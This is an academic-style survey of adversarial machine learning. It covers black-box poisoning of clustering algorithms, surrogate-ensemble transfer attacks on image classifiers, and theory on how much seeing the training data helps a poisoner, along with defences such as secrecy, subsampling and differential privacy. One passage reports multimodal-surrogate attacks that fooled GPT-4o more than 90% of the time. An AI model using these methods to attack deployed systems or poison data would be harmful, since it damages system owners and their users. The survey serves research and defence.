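Most clustering algorithms have no useful gradient, because a small change in the data either leaves the groups unchanged or makes a sample jump from one to another. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) presents an attack that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. The attacker has the data, can alter some of the samples, and can have the defender's system cluster the altered data a limited number of times. A genetic algorithm combines and randomly alters earlier attempts, favouring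 those that changed the grouping most with the least alteration to the data.

With 110 queries, the attack seriously damaged the output of three common clustering methods on images of clothing. Cinà and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited queries, the search will find the best possible attack with probability 1. Unlimited queries can therefore completely replace knowledge of the algorithm, but the proof gives no such guarantee for 110. Even 110 queries require a lot of access, since the analysts in the malware example would have to regroup their collection 110 times and show the attacker the result each time.

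In one experiment, Cinà and colleagues tested an attacker who did not have the real data. They drew two random sets of 1,600 images, half ankle boots and half shirts, and designed the attack on one set. It still damaged the clustering when tested on the other. Images altered to confuse K-means++, a clustering algorithm that groups samples around central points, also reduced the accuracy of support vector machines, random forests and a neural network. The attack pushed samples of one kind towards the centre of the other, which would probably mislead almost any method that relies on similarity.

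*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, January 2026) uses a surrogate even though its attacker knows how the target works. The target is HDBSCAN*, which finds groups in densely populated regions and treats isolated points as noise. Rerunning it for every candidate attack is slow, so the attacker uses an approximate version that can update its groups when a few samples move. On handwritten digits, with 1% of the samples altered, this was on average 27 times faster than attacking HDBSCAN* directly. Across four datasets, the two approaches did similar damage. The same shortcut might make it practical to test an attack against many possible systems, which took too much computation with the 2013 methods.

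Villani and colleagues also tested what happens when the surrogate imitates the wrong algorithm. They set it to imitate HDBSCAN*, the related method DBSCAN*, or single linkage, and tried the resulting attacks on six algorithms. The table gives the results on one dataset when the attacker could alter 10% of the samples. A score of 1 means the attack left the grouping unchanged, and 0 means the new grouping matched the old one no better than chance.

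| Algorithm under attack | Surrogate imitates HDBSCAN* | Surrogate imitates DBSCAN* | Surrogate imitates single linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN* | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| DBSCAN* | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Single linkage | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Complete linkage | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Average linkage | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ward's linkage | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Attacks on HDBSCAN* were almost useless when the attacker used the wrong algorithm as a surrogate. On a second dataset, the choice hardly mattered: the wrong surrogates scored 0.08 and 0.10, and the right one scored 0.00. The scores for DBSCAN* and single linkage in the table were almost the same when the attacker had a smaller budget, so they are of little use for judging the choice of surrogate.

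The surrogate that imitated HDBSCAN* did at least as much damage as the other two to every algorithm, on both datasets and with both budgets. An attacker limited to one of the three would therefore have done best to choose it, whichever of the six algorithms the defender used.

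## Averaging an attack over many candidate systems

An attacker who relies on one surrogate drops the average from the 2013 formula. They can restore much of it by building several surrogates and looking for a single attack that works well against all of them. If θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_M are systems drawn at random from the attacker's distribution μ, then:

E_{θ∼μ}[g(A′; θ)] ≈ (1/M) Σ g(A′; θᵢ)

The attacker chooses the attack in Ω that maximizes the right-hand side. They don't have to list every possible system or write down its probability, as long as they can generate systems so that likelier ones appear more often.

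In the two-system example, when both systems are equally likely, an attacker who can average exactly chooses attack c and gains 6, while one who copies a single system expects to gain 4.5. An attacker who draws two systems gets one of each half the time and chooses c. The other half of the time, both draws are the same system and the attacker chooses a or b, so the average gain is 5.25. The average rises to about 5.6 with nine draws and about 5.9 with 51.

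Most research on this method concerns evasion of image classifiers. The attacker usually replaces the gain with the classifier's loss and follows the gradient averaged over the candidate systems. Expectation over transformation also follows an average gradient, but it averages over random draws instead of different systems.

### Ensembles and Bayesian surrogates

Liu and others showed in 2017 that attacks built on an ensemble, or group, of networks with different architectures (layouts of layers) transfer better to other networks. An attack that fools several different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Li, Guo and colleagues measured the benefit on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023). Attacks built on one network fooled seven others about 27% of the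 time on average. The 2017 method, using that network and three more, raised this to 46.58%.

The four networks in such an ensemble are only a loose stand-in for μ, since the attacker simply takes what is available and weights it equally. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, start instead from what the attacker does not know. Their attacker knows the target's architecture, its training data, and how strongly training penalised large weights, but not the trained weights, and cannot query the target. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random batches, so two runs of the same procedure give two different networks. From the attacker's viewpoint, the target's weights w are therefore random variables. Gubri and colleagues argue that they roughly follow the Bayesian posterior:

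p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

Here p(w) is the prior, the attacker's belief about the weights before taking the data D into account, and p(D | w) measures how well a network with those weights predicts the training labels. The posterior is the attacker's μ when the candidate systems differ only in their weights. The attacker looks for the small change δ to an image x that minimises the average probability the networks give to the correct label y:

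minimise E_{w∼p(w | D)}[p(y | x + δ, w)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The most direct way to sample such networks is to repeat the defender's training procedure many times. Each run gives a draw from the distribution that produced the target, and Gubri and colleagues accept that this would be the best method for an attacker with unlimited computing power. Their method saves computation by collecting several networks from one training run. It repeatedly increases the training step size to move the weights to a new region, then reduces it, adds noise, and saves a few versions of the network. Each step of the attack uses a different saved version, so the attack takes no longer than one on a single network.

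On ImageNet, when the attacker knew the architecture, the saved networks did as well as four to six independently trained ones and used 29% to 40% of the training computation.

An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can weight each candidate by how well it explains the data. Gubri and colleagues weighted the candidates equally. They attacked each of five architectures in turn, using the other four as surrogates. On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 82% of the time, depending on the target, with one ordinary network per architecture, and between 79% and 96% of the time with the sampled networks. Averaging helped even though the samples never included the target's own architecture, which means the attacker's distribution in effect gave the true system a probability of zero.

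On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the gains were smaller under the same kind of limit on pixel changes, and one target showed no gain. Four independently trained networks per architecture did better against all five targets but took four times as much training. The sampled networks are therefore best seen as an approximation to repeated training that requires less computation.

Some of the improvement comes from an easier search rather than from hedging. When Gubri and colleagues limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, ordinary surrogates for the smaller images often had gradients too close to zero to follow. The sampled networks had this problem less often, which probably explains the largest gains. Gubri and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory depends on ordinary training behaving roughly like Bayesian sampling, which experiments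 support but no one has proved.

### A distribution around one network's weights

Li and colleagues build a distribution from a single trained network. They place a Gaussian around its weights, draw new weights from it at each step, and attack the average. They tested this on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, as the surrogate and I-FGSM as the attack. I-FGSM repeatedly changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The table shows how often the attack fooled six networks of other types, and how often it fooled the hardest of them to fool, a PyramidNet.

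| Surrogate | Average success on six unseen networks | Success on PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 43.06% | 12.70% |
| Gaussian around its weights | 57.36% | 19.61% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 78.98% | 41.50% |
| The same, with a learned covariance | 83.38% | 48.93% |

The second row best isolates the effect of averaging, because the network at the centre of the Gaussian is unchanged. Averaging raised success by 14.3 percentage points. Even this figure slightly overstates the gain, because it uses whichever of several Gaussian widths succeeded most on the targets, and a real attacker could not know that in advance.

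The third row adds fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained the network further so that it would stay accurate even if its weights shifted in the most damaging direction. This made the networks drawn from the Gaussian more accurate, but it also changed the network at the centre, whose accuracy in one test rose from 91.68% to 92.65%. The further gain of 21.6 points therefore combines better averaging with a better surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks from smoother surrogates often transfer better, so the effect of the better surrogate could be large.

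The last row uses a spread learned from how the weights moved during training, instead of an equal spread in every direction. It also moves the centre, this time to an average of the weights at different stages of training, so this gain, too, combines the effects of both changes.

The Gaussian was not a literal belief about the targets, since no choice of weights can turn a ResNet-18 into a PyramidNet. Li and colleagues chose an equal spread at first because they thought the real distribution of targets was nearly impossible to estimate. Averaging over the Gaussian probably works by removing the parts of an attack that depend on the surrogate's exact weights. This helps the attacker, but it also means a high success rate is not evidence that the attacker's μ was accurate.

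### More surrogates and recent results

In theory, adding surrogates brings diminishing returns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, prove that with T surrogates drawn independently from the distribution the attacker cares about, the shortfall from the best possible average loss is roughly proportional to 1/T when T is large.

They then built attacks on up to 64 public image classifiers and tried them on seven others. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as "ship", which is harder than causing any error. Over this range, the success rate followed:

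success rate = α log T + C

C depends on the experiment and α on the target. Each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points, so going from one to two helped about as much as going from 32 to 64. Liu and colleagues also fooled GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, more than 90% of the time, using a group of models that match images with text as surrogates. They point out that public classifiers trained on the same photographs are not truly independent draws, so the theorem does not explain the measured curve.

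Simple averaging can fail when there are many surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks increasingly cancelled out, until the attack stopped making progress. They avoided this with a search method that favours weaknesses the surrogates share. Memory is another, smaller limit. For one standard attack, *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports a selective ensemble that matched a full ensemble's average success rate of 45.2% with 13.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 18.4.

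By 2026, attackers could get very high transfer rates from one network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 attacks and tested most of them with a single surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 1,000 images. I-FGSM had an average success rate of 27.7% and the best method, OPS, 91.2%, or 21.7% and 90.4% when the surrogate itself is excluded. OPS averages over randomly altered versions of the surrogate and its input, which imitates a range of networks without training any. It did worst against a network trained to resist attacks, where it succeeded 60.9% of the time and I-FGSM almost 40%.

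Wang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 steps out of 255, compared with 4 in the CIFAR-10 experiment in the table, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. They also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones that the newer attacks' designers had left out of their comparisons.

### Learning from the defender's outputs

Most of these attacks give every surrogate equal weight. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, propose an attacker who weights the candidates by how plausible they are. The system under attack is a Bayesian model, which averages its predictions over many possible parameter values instead of using one fitted set. An attacker who doesn't know which model the defender uses considers candidates M₁ to M_K, with prior weights π₁ to π_K, and averages their predictions for an altered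 input x′:

p(y | x′, D) = Σ πᵢ p(y | x′, D, Mᵢ)

The attack averages over each candidate's own parameters and over the candidates. The first average is part of how the defender's system works, and the second represents the attacker's uncertainty. To run the attack, the attacker picks a candidate at random according to the weights each time they need a sample. For a continuous family of models, the sum over candidates becomes an integral.

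Unlike the 2013 formula, this proposal averages the candidates' predictions before scoring the attack. Suppose the attacker wants the defender's model to predict 3. For some altered input, one candidate predicts 1 and an equally likely one predicts 5. The average prediction is 3, so the attack looks perfect, but it will miss by 2 whichever candidate is the real model. The 2013 formula scores the attack against each candidate first and then averages the scores, which correctly gives a miss of 2. The order makes no difference for Gubri and colleagues, because their score is the predicted probability itself.

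Arce and colleagues suggest that an attacker who sees some of the defender's outputs can use them to refine the weights. Bayes' rule gives the new distribution after an output z:

μ(θ | z) = P(z | θ) μ(θ) / Σ P(z | θ′) μ(θ′)

The denominator sums over all candidate systems θ′. Each system's probability rises or falls according to how well it predicted the output.

In the two-system example, suppose the attacker submits one test file and learns whether the analysts' software put it in an existing group. The probability of a yes is 0.9 under system 1 and 0.2 under system 2. Starting from equal odds, the overall probability of a yes is:

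0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

After a yes, the probability of system 1 rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The attacker chooses a and expects a gain of 8.2. After a no, which has probability 0.45, the probability of system 1 falls to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. The attacker then chooses b and expects 7.1. The average before the answer arrives is:

0.55 × 8.18 + 0.45 × 7.11 = 7.7

The attacker expects a gain of 6 without the answer and 9 with perfect knowledge, so one imperfect answer provides more than half of what perfect knowledge would add. By the convexity result, such an answer cannot lower the expected gain on average if it costs nothing. A second independent answer of the same quality would raise the expected gain only to 8.1. If the two answers disagreed, the attacker would go back to attack c.

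An attacker with M sampled networks can apply the same rule by multiplying each network's weight by the probability it gave to the output. This works well if one of the samples is close to the target. If none is, the weights will still tend to concentrate on whichever candidate fits best, leaving the attacker with a single wrong surrogate. Gubri and colleagues cite a related point from earlier work on prediction, that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates and gradually selects it, whereas a plain ensemble may do better when the true model is missing.

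A more practical approach is to adjust the weights until the attack works, without estimating which candidate is most likely. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) does this with 20 surrogates. It builds an attack from a weighted combination of them, submits it to the target, and uses the response to choose new weights. Because the method searches over 20 weights instead of thousands of pixels, it needed about three queries on average to make a target give a chosen wrong answer.

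Arce and colleagues did not test their weighted candidates or the updating. Each of their experiments with limited knowledge uses one stand-in model. In the main experiment, a winery misreports a wine's chemical measurements to a rating agency to raise the agency's estimate of the wine's value from about 1.4 to 3. With moderate misreporting, a winery that knew everything about the agency's model reached the target almost exactly, as did one that guessed the model's architecture wrongly. A winery with only a third of the training data missed by 0.73. One that knew only the seven most informative of the 11 measurements missed by 0.43, and one that knew only the seven least informative missed by 1.36. Arce and colleagues call even this last attack reasonably effective, but the wine started only about 1.6 from the target.

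In a simpler test on artificial data, the attacker had different data from the same source and a different prior. Small changes to the input worked about as well as they did with full knowledge, but larger ones worked much less well. When the attacker tried to make the model less certain of its prediction, attacks of every strength failed. These results show that how much missing knowledge weakens an attack depends on the attacker's goal, but they cannot show how much averaging over candidates would help.

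### When the surrogates come from the wrong distribution

The main objection to all these methods is that the attacker samples from a distribution they chose, while the real target comes from somewhere else. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, separate this problem from the others. They define an attack's risk, R, as its expected failure over a distribution of models, and split the risk on real targets into two parts:

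R_target(A′) = R_surrogate(A′) + [R_target(A′) − R_surrogate(A′)]

The first term is the risk on the surrogate distribution, which the attacker can reduce with a better search and more samples. The bracketed term is the transferability gap. Drawing more samples from the surrogate distribution does not correct errors in the distribution itself.

Suppose an attacker in the two-system example puts the probability of system 1 at 0.7, but only 40% of the companies they might attack use it. They will choose attack a, expecting a gain of 7, but will gain 4 on average. Attack c would have gained 6 under either distribution. Drawing a thousand surrogates instead of ten will only make them more likely to choose a.

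Zheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap. In the simplest version, for losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the largest difference in average loss between surrogates and targets, taken over the attacks that do well on the surrogates. Differences between models matter only if they affect those attacks. But the attacker cannot calculate this bound, because it depends on the unseen targets. The full version also includes a term for the limited number of surrogates. This term grows with the number of pixels and will usually be large for a full-size photograph. The bound is therefore more useful as a guide to choosing surrogates than as a guarantee.

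They advise choosing surrogates with different weaknesses. They use two families of architecture, train some networks in each family normally and others adversarially (with attacked images included in the training), and take several networks from each of the four resulting groups.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) shows why the training method matters. It tests attacks built on four architectures, each trained both normally and adversarially, against eight larger adversarially trained networks. Attacks from the normally trained surrogates reduced the targets' average accuracy to 48.09%, while those from the adversarially trained surrogates reduced it to 13.16%. An attacker who sampled hundreds of normally trained networks might therefore badly underestimate how vulnerable a defended target is. The adversarially trained surrogates also produced stronger attacks on normally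 trained targets, reducing accuracy to 26.58% instead of 32.88%.

Evaluators know θ0 for their own system, so they can measure the gap. They can build the attack on the surrogates, then compare its average success on fresh networks from the same distribution with its success on the real system. A large difference means that the assumed μ describes the target poorly, though the evaluator still has to decide whether a real attacker would make the same mistake.

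### Average success and a single attempt

Researchers still judge these attacks mainly by average success. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, uses a standard set of 1,000 images and eight networks. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that average success exaggerates the danger, because many attackers cannot risk failure. They describe somebody who alters their appearance to get past an airport's face-recognition system. Even an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable to that person, because it leaves a 20% chance of being caught.

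Expected gain can take this into account if g includes the loss from failure. If getting through is worth 1 to the attacker and being caught means a loss of L, the expected gain from an attempt is 0.8 − 0.2L, so the attacker should not try if L is greater than 4. The airport example is therefore an argument against treating a success rate as the gain, but not against the 2013 formula. It also shows why more information does not necessarily make an attack safer. In the two-system example, the attacker who uses the imperfect answer expects 7.7 but gains nothing 15% of the time, whereas attack c always gains 6.

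Katzir and Elovici claim that attackers cannot predict whether a particular attack will transfer. They gave the attacker the target's architecture, training method and data, so that the attacker's model differed from the target only in its random starting weights. They attacked 1,000 images of handwritten digits in 100 ways each and tried the results on 100 such targets. On average, only 8% of attempts succeeded, compared with 36% on CIFAR-10.

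They then built matching attacks on two CIFAR-10 surrogates that also differed only in their starting weights. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because both attacks failed. When they left out attacks that never fooled any target, agreement fell to 27%.

These experiments are weak evidence about averaged attacks because each attack, like the digit attack in the FAIL experiments, used a single surrogate and only just fooled it. Attacks that fool the surrogate by a wider margin, or that have to fool many networks at once, should be less sensitive to starting weights.

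The results also suggest that attackers can predict some of the outcomes. With the digits, success varied much more between images than between attacks on the same image. An attacker could train a set of stand-ins, test each image on them, and use only the images that nearly always worked. Katzir and Elovici found very few images with a success rate of even 80%, so this attacker would seldom act. The attacker would also need the right kind of stand-in. When Katzir and Elovici tried the same digit attacks on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, 74% succeeded on average, but success rates on the forests were only weakly correlated with those on the neural networks (0.24).

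## Knowing where the data come from versus knowing the data

An attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and the exact distribution of the training data may still lack useful information, namely which examples the defender collected. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much a poisoner gains by seeing those examples. They call an attacker data-oblivious if they know only the distribution, and data-aware if they have also seen the examples.

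### Two games that differ in the order of moves

The main setting is feature selection. Suppose a researcher has a table of patient data and wants to know which measurements predict how severe a disease becomes. A drug company might add false records to make an irrelevant measurement look important, then use the result to advertise a medicine.

The data-oblivious game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the feature-selection algorithm and the distribution D that the data come from, writes k poisoned rows.
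2. The evaluator draws n rows of training data from D.
3. The evaluator runs the algorithm on the clean rows, then again with the poisoned rows added.
4. The attacker wins if the two runs select different features.

The data-aware game reverses the order of steps 1 and 2, and the attacker sees the n rows before writing the poison. Both games limit the size of the numbers in each poisoned row, because otherwise a single row could have an unlimited effect.

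Let S be the training data, and let the gain g be 1 if the attacker wins and 0 otherwise. The expected gain is then the probability of winning:

data-oblivious: max over A′ of E_{S∼Dⁿ}[g(A′; S)]

data-aware: E_{S∼Dⁿ}[max over A′ of g(A′; S)]

The oblivious attacker's μ is Dⁿ, the distribution that generates the data, so they know how likely different datasets are but not which one was drawn. The aware attacker's μ is a Dirac measure on the actual dataset. The general upper bound for perfect knowledge implies that the aware attacker wins at least as often as the oblivious one, but it does not determine how large the difference can be.

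### The separation theorem

Deng and colleagues answer this for LASSO, which chooses the weights θ that minimise:

‖Y − Xθ‖² + 2λ‖θ‖₁

X is the table of features, Y lists the outcomes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty that drops features.

The theorem holds for any poisoning budget k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, such as 0.001 and 0.999. For each choice, there is a feature-selection problem in which LASSO very probably selects the right features from clean data, no oblivious attacker with k rows wins with probability above ε₁, and an aware attacker with k rows wins with probability at least ε₂.

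The proof depends on how LASSO rejects a feature. Let rᵢ be the model's error on row i. LASSO gives feature j a weight of zero as long as:

|cⱼ| < λ, where cⱼ = Σ Xᵢⱼ rᵢ

An irrelevant feature will still match the errors slightly by chance, so cⱼ is rarely exactly zero. The attacker can raise cⱼ by 1 by adding a row with a 1 in feature j, zeros elsewhere, and an outcome of 1, or lower it by 1 by using an outcome of −1 instead. So λ − |cⱼ| rows are enough to get the feature selected.

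A feature is unstable if k rows can force it into the selection. A distribution is resilient if any k rows chosen in advance have at most a small chance of changing the selection. If a resilient distribution also nearly always produces an unstable feature, the aware attacker can find that feature, while the oblivious attacker has to guess which one it is. Deng and colleagues show that a distribution with normally distributed features can have both properties, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be the unstable one.

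Suppose there are 100,000 irrelevant features, each cⱼ is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10, λ is 60, and the attacker has 20 rows. A feature is unstable if |cⱼ| is at least 40, which has a probability of about 0.00006. On average six features are unstable, and the chance of at least one is 99.8%, so an aware attacker almost always wins. An oblivious attacker who puts all 20 rows on one feature and guesses the sign wins about once in 32,000 attempts. Spreading the rows over 20 features works even less often, because each feature would then need a chance value of 59.

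In this example, the chance that clean data alone push some irrelevant feature past 60 is about 2 in 10,000. Deng and colleagues' bound for the oblivious attacker omits this risk, which grows with the number of features. The theorem still holds because one can choose parameters that keep the risk small.

The difference looks smaller when measured in rows. The largest |cⱼ| among 100,000 features will typically be about 45, so the aware attacker needs about 15 rows, while the oblivious attacker needs 60 for an even chance. Seeing the data reduces the number of rows needed to about a quarter, and the success rates are far apart only for budgets between 15 and 60 rows.

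More data can also protect against both attackers. Thakurta and Smith had already proved that LASSO resists a fixed number of poisoned rows, even from an aware attacker, if the clean dataset is large enough. In the example, a hundred times as many clean rows would raise the standard deviation to 100 and the matching λ to 600. An aware attacker with 20 rows would then need a feature with a chance value of 580, and fewer than one in a thousand datasets would contain one.

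### Attackers who see part of the data

Deng and colleagues also tested attackers between the two extremes. They generated 300 rows with 500,000 normally distributed features and showed the attacker a random share of the rows, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. The attacker chose the feature that looked most unstable in those rows, or a random feature if it had seen none. They then counted how many poisoned rows it took to get that feature selected, and averaged the counts over 30 random splits. An attacker with no rows needed far more poisoned rows than one with all the rows, and the number fell gradually as the share increased.

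The test was repeated on real data. SMK contains measurements of 19,993 genes from 187 smokers, some with lung cancer, and TOX contains measurements of 5,748 genes from 171 patients. Results on both were much like those on the artificial data, and even attackers who saw data from half the people could not identify the weakest gene. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel is a feature, the number of poisoned rows fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data.

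Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. With fewer than 200 patients and thousands of genes, chance largely determines which gene is nearest the threshold, so an attacker with data on half the patients learns little about which gene it is in the whole group. Digit images are more regular, and the same pixels tend to be informative in any large sample, so an attacker can use part of the collection to find the weak pixels in the rest.

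Because of this regularity, the MNIST attacker with no data is also weaker than a true data-oblivious attacker, who knows the source and could study other images of digits. Picking a feature at random is the best an oblivious attacker can do when features are interchangeable, but pixels are not. The comparison at 0% therefore probably exaggerates how much protection secrecy would give on MNIST.

### Attackers who do not know the source

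An appendix to the same paper covers classification. The data are points scattered around the centre of a plane, and a line through the centre separates the two labels. The learner picks the line with the fewest errors on the training data. Deng and colleagues prove that an aware attacker who adds poison equal to a fraction ε of the data can cause an error rate proportional to ε, while an oblivious attacker can add only an error proportional to ε² on average. With 10% poison and plenty of data, these bounds are at least about 5% error for the aware attacker and at most about 2% for the oblivious one.

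The oblivious attacker does not know where the true line is, because the proof fixes the poison first and then averages over all possible lines. An attacker who knew the line could place mislabelled points beside it without seeing any training data. The "data-aware" attack in the accompanying experiment does this, with a formula that uses the true line and the budget but none of the 1,000 training points. The error it caused grew in proportion to the budget, while three kinds of random poison had no consistent effect. The classification result is therefore good evidence that knowing the source helps, but it provides little evidence about the value of seeing the data.

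Beatson, Wang and Liu had already distinguished these kinds of ignorance in *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016). Their blind attacker knows only a family of distributions that includes the true one. Their informed attacker knows the true distribution but not the sample, like Deng and colleagues' data-oblivious attacker in the LASSO game.

| Attacker | Knows the family of possible sources | Knows the true source | Has seen the training data |
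|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Yes | No | No |
| Data-oblivious, or informed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data-aware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Beatson and colleagues analysed the blind attacker and left the informed one to future work. They found that blind attackers can do serious harm if they control enough of the data. In one attack, the malicious data imitate another member of the family, so the learner struggles to tell which source is genuine. If a share α of the n data points is genuine, their bound on the learner's accuracy treats the whole dataset as equivalent to a clean sample of size:

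n(2α − 1)²/(1 − α)

When 60% of the data is genuine, 1,000 points count as only 100. At 50%, the learner cannot identify the right source no matter how much data it has. But the formula shows no loss when at least 75% of the data is genuine, so it gives no evidence that a blind attacker who controls a few per cent of the data can do much damage.

Deng and colleagues' result on deletion is a better test of what an attacker gains by seeing the data. Their oblivious attacker must choose which row positions to delete without seeing the rows. However well the attacker knows the source, this amounts to deleting rows at random, which leaves the learner with a slightly smaller clean sample. An aware attacker can delete every point between the true line and a slightly rotated one, so the learner cannot tell the two lines apart.

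Part of this advantage comes from capability. The oblivious attacker could do similar damage without seeing any rows if they knew the true line and could set up a rule in advance, such as a filter that drops any point in a chosen region.

### When seeing the data adds little

Xiao and colleagues found that attackers of LASSO did about equally well with the real data and with surrogate data. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that some problems have a large gap. Their attacker wanted to raise the overall error and did not need to find one accidental weakness. The attacker also had far fewer features to search. With 114 features, the largest |cⱼ| in the numerical example would be about 27 instead of 45, so looking for it would save fewer rows.

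The budget was also generous. Xiao and colleagues allowed up to 75 rows, and in the example, an attacker who aimed that many at a randomly chosen feature would succeed 93% of the time.

In online learning, a model updates after each new item. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) distinguishes online attackers, who know only the earlier items when they alter the next one, from offline attackers, who know the whole sequence. An online attacker is data-aware about past items but has to guess future ones. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) uses a similar pair of attackers, but they also differ in their goals and in where they may insert poison, so comparing the damage they do would not isolate the value of knowing future items.

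*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) comes closer to isolating the difference between knowing where the data come from and knowing the data. The attacker may alter each item as it arrives, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The attacker knows the learning rule but neither the future items nor their distribution, and so estimates the distribution from the items seen so far and plans ahead.

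In one test, a clustering algorithm received 500 numbers from two groups centred on −1 and 1, and the attacker tried to move its estimates of the centres to −3 and 3. The attacker's total score combined the size of their changes with the distance still left to the target, so lower was better. It was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for an attacker who minimised only the immediate score at each step, 1,265 for one who planned ahead, and 1,256 for a clairvoyant attacker who knew all 500 numbers in advance. Planning ahead therefore lowered the score far more than knowing the numbers in advance did. On ten tasks with real data, the planner matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven cases where it had time to look 80 steps ahead.

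Zhang and colleagues' planner simulated only one possible future at a time. They found that averaging over several was unnecessary, because the target depended on the general drift of the data, which any typical future would reproduce. They also proved that the attacker's loss from not knowing the distribution is at most proportional to the error in the attacker's estimate of it. But with the settings used in the experiments, this bound is informative only if the total error in the estimated probabilities is below about 1%, so the experimental results are better evidence.

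Foresight must help in some problems. Deng and colleagues point out that an online attacker falls between their two extremes, so in their LASSO problem either seeing past data must help the attacker, or seeing future data as well must help further.

### Secret training data as a defence

Deng and colleagues argue that keeping training data secret is a legitimate defence, unlike hiding the algorithm. In the data-oblivious game, the only secret is which sample the defender drew. They compare this sample to the secret randomness that protects a cryptographic system. They also suggest that organisations could train a model together using protocols that show each one only its own records, and that protection from poisoning would give them a new reason to respect privacy.

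The argument is consistent with Kerckhoffs' principle, which allows a system to depend on a secret key. But training data make a poor key because they are hard to replace after a leak. The owner of a leaked key can generate another, but a hospital cannot easily replace its patient records. Many datasets are also not fully secret, since they come from public repositories or from contributors who know their own entries.

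A small leak may also be enough. In the numerical example, the attacker needs only the name of one unstable feature out of 100,000, which takes 17 bits to specify, and the direction in which to push it. The full table contains far more information, but nearly all of it is irrelevant to this attack. A published list of how strongly each feature correlates with the outcome might reveal which feature is unstable.

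Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Deng and colleagues note that its guarantees against poisoning hold even if the attacker has seen all the data. A defender who can accept the loss of accuracy therefore doesn't need to rely on keeping the data secret.

### Replacing secrecy with random selection

A defender may also get the benefit of secrecy without keeping anything secret beforehand. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, propose collecting a larger dataset than the algorithm needs, letting the attacker see and poison it, and then training on a random subset. The attacker cannot tell which rows the learner will use.

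They give an example of an algorithm that needs this protection. It counts the heads in a large number of fair coin tosses and accepts if the total is a multiple of 100. An attacker who sees the tosses can force it to accept by adding at most 99 heads, but one who must choose the extra tosses in advance can barely change the 1% chance of acceptance. If the algorithm counts only a random part of the tosses, the attacker who sees them can no longer control the total.

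Blanc and colleagues prove that this works for every algorithm when the attacker can only add data. They apply the result to Deng and colleagues' theorem and conclude that LASSO would resist the data-aware attacker if it first took a random subsample. The two results are compatible because Deng and colleagues fix both the algorithm and the amount of data, while Blanc and colleagues let the defender change both.

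Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extend the result to attackers who delete, replace or relabel data, and to some who see only the earlier part of a stream. They conclude that private data give little more robustness than public data. If the original algorithm uses n rows, the larger dataset needs a number of rows proportional to at most:

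n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴

Here d is the number of values the attacker could change a row to, and ε is the tolerated difference in the attacker's chance of success. For 300 rows and ε = 0.1, n⁴/ε⁴ alone is 81 trillion. The true requirement may be much lower, but the theorem does not show that subsampling is practical for a study of 187 smokers. Secrecy may be a more realistic way to protect a dataset that small.

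Some increase in sample size is unavoidable when the attacker can see the sample. Blanc and Valiant consider a learner who draws numbers uniformly from an unknown subset of 1 to m and wants to estimate the size of the subset. About √m draws are enough if the attacker deletes data without seeing the sample, but the learner needs about m if the attacker sees it. If m is a million, that is roughly 1,000 draws compared with a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

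How much more harm an aware attacker can do than an oblivious one depends heavily on the task. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) studied a learner deciding whether the mean of normally distributed data is zero or at least a certain distance from it. When the data have very many dimensions and the attacker controls 1% of them, an aware attacker can force the learner to collect about 100 times as much data as an oblivious one can, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If the learner has to estimate the mean instead, the two attackers are equally powerful.

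Canonne and colleagues call secrecy a potential partial defence against poisoning. Their results suggest that it would be hard to use in this case, because the test that needs less data against an oblivious attacker takes an impractical amount of computation. They give strong evidence that no efficient test can do the same.

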